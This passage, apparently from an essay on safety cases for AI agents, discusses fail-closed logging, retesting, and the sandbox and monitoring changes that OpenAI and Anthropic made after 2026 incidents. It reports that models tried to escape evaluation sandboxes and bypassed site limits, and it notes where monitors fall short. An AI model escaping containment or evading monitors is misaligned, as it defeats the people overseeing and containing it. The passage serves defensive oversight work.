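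This rule reduces availability because each action now needs several components to work at once. If the approval store, the stop flag and the log are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are available together 0.999³ = 99.7% of the time. Expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year for one component to about 26 hours for all three. The log in the example adds to this downtime because no commit can finish while either of its two servers is down.

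A delay of some hours is usually tolerable for refunds, but it would be less tolerable for an agent that manages hospital beds, where refusing to act can itself do harm. In that case, the developer has to decide in advance which actions may continue without a log or a fresh check of the stop flag, and list them as known exceptions. Otherwise someone will probably improvise a bypass during the first long outage. Stopping halfway through a task can also cause problems, such as a subscription cancelled without its refund, so the platform should have a rule for whether a worker finishes a task it has begun.

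### Testing again after every change

A form describes the system on the day of the tests. A program can compare the versions and settings on the form with those on the live machines and mark the form as expired when they differ. It should check at least the database, its client library, the operating system and the filter's rules. If the AI model is replaced, the 300 power cuts are as informative as before, but the week that the old model spent trying to escape is weak evidence of what a more capable one could do.

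Retesting is practical only if it is automatic. Cockroach Labs, which makes the database CockroachDB, says it starts a five-machine cluster every night and runs seven Jepsen workloads, each combined with several kinds of fault. For a long time the tests reported many failures, and until the company found one real bug, all of them came from the test automation rather than the database. With so many false alarms, engineers might get used to ignoring failed tests. The company says it has since made the tests reliable.

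### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After their incidents, both companies announced changes that correspond to entries on the form. The descriptions in the table come from OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's August post.

| Company | Change | Entry it helps to fill | Stage in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate network controls around the sandbox and around the whole cluster | Fault model: one compromised part should not open the internet | In use for high-risk code |
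| OpenAI | Automated probes of whether controls work | Who tested it, and how | Being added |
| OpenAI | Tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm | How a breach would be noticed | Being added |
| OpenAI | A pause if responders can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | What the system does then | In use |
| Anthropic | No outside connection by default except to the model's interface | Exact promise | In force for cyber evaluations |
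| Anthropic | A check of the settings before every evaluation | Version and configuration | In force for cyber evaluations |
| Anthropic | An attempt by the tested model to escape, under close supervision and without internet access | Who tested it, and how | In force for cyber evaluations |
| Anthropic | A classifier that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person | The last two entries | In use |

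OpenAI's 30-minute rule fails closed, because an alert that nobody can explain leads to a pause. In June, by contrast, responders had advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Anthropic has had a related problem with its training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's rule makes it harder to dismiss a warning in this way.

A group of agents can still do a lot in half an hour, and the rule depends on people answering. OpenAI is building a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responds. Anthropic's classifier acts sooner, before the tool call runs, but it helps only with attempts it recognises. Anyone citing it in a safety case would also need to know what happens when the classifier is down.

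Anthropic also changed how prompts describe the boundary. It now recommends the instruction "You should not access the internet" over a statement that the model has no access. The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

Neither list helps much with the entry on known exceptions, but Anthropic later removed one of those exceptions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October. A safety argument needs no evidence about an exception that no longer exists, though removing this one makes the evaluations somewhat less realistic.

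### What outsiders can verify

A customer can check much of a claim about published software by running Jepsen's public test programs. Few people outside OpenAI or Anthropic can try a connection from one of those companies' sandboxes, so most readers have only the companies' descriptions of the changes.

Independent reviewers have differed in what they could see and what they could publish. METR's team worked inside OpenAI and reports that, except where noted, the company removed nothing that mattered to the team's conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of research and not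 containment, reviewers saw internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative. A reviewer may therefore see good evidence that readers can't assess.

METR wants outside investigators to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes of an incident, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic has signed an agreement for an outside investigation of its incidents. As a smaller step, a developer could let an auditor choose a few machines at random and run the connection check on them. This would take an afternoon and expose no trade secrets, but it would cover only the simplest part of claim D.

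### What the strong version costs

Testing mostly takes people's time. Jepsen estimates two to four days to automate the installation of a system, one to five days for a first workload and about a week for basic faults, so a skilled tester may need two or three weeks to get a first useful result. Repeating the test takes much less of the tester's time. If one power cut takes ten minutes, including the restart and the comparison, 300 take 50 hours of machine time.

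Rebuilding the infrastructure takes far more time and staff. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, mostly before the July incidents, and paused most new product features. After the incidents, it also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies run unusually dangerous tests, so a firm that handles refunds should expect to need much less time and staff.

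Some commercial database licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. A customer may still be able to test in private, but can't show the results to the readers of a safety case. Suppliers have some reason to be more open, since Jepsen has found that database users show "surprising goodwill" towards companies that accept public criticism and commit to improving. A developer choosing between two similar products could reasonably prefer the one whose supplier lets customers publish test results.

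Hosted services are harder to test, because a customer can't cut the power to a cloud provider's servers and the provider may install updates on its own schedule. The fault-model entry for a hosted log may therefore have to record that nobody outside the provider has tested power loss. The customer can still run consistency tests without injecting faults, which were enough to expose the long forks in Amazon RDS, and can cut its own connection to see whether the workers fail closed. It can also record the version that the service reports and retest whenever it changes. Only a continuous end-to-end check is likely to detect a change that the provider makes without updating the version number.

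### When the documentation is enough

Developers can't and shouldn't test everything this thoroughly. Barrett and colleagues argue that the simplifications in a safety case need only be "true enough for the decision in hand", and that more critical decisions require more evidence. Suppose the company also has an agent that sorts product reviews into topics. It can't send messages or spend money, and the company uses its log only to divide the computing bill between departments. If a power cut loses two minutes of entries, the bill is off by a few cents. The database's manual is a good enough source for the claim here, so three weeks of fault injection would be unnecessary.

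The same database could hold both logs, so the decision depends on the consequences of a failure, not on the product. Documentation is a reasonable basis if the worst loss is small, people can reverse it, and no other safeguard relies on the same guarantee. The developer should still fill in the form and write "nobody" under testing. Otherwise a colleague may later reuse the claim for refunds, thinking someone has checked it.

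Developers can easily underestimate the stakes when a component confines a capable agent. Anthropic acknowledges that a test environment may look low-risk because its targets are all fictional, but that an advanced agent can be a substantial threat on its own. The stakes of claim D depend on what the agent could do outside the sandbox, even if the sandbox contains nothing of value. A developer could rely on the manual for the review-sorting agent's log and still run the connection check, which takes only minutes, on the agent's sandbox.
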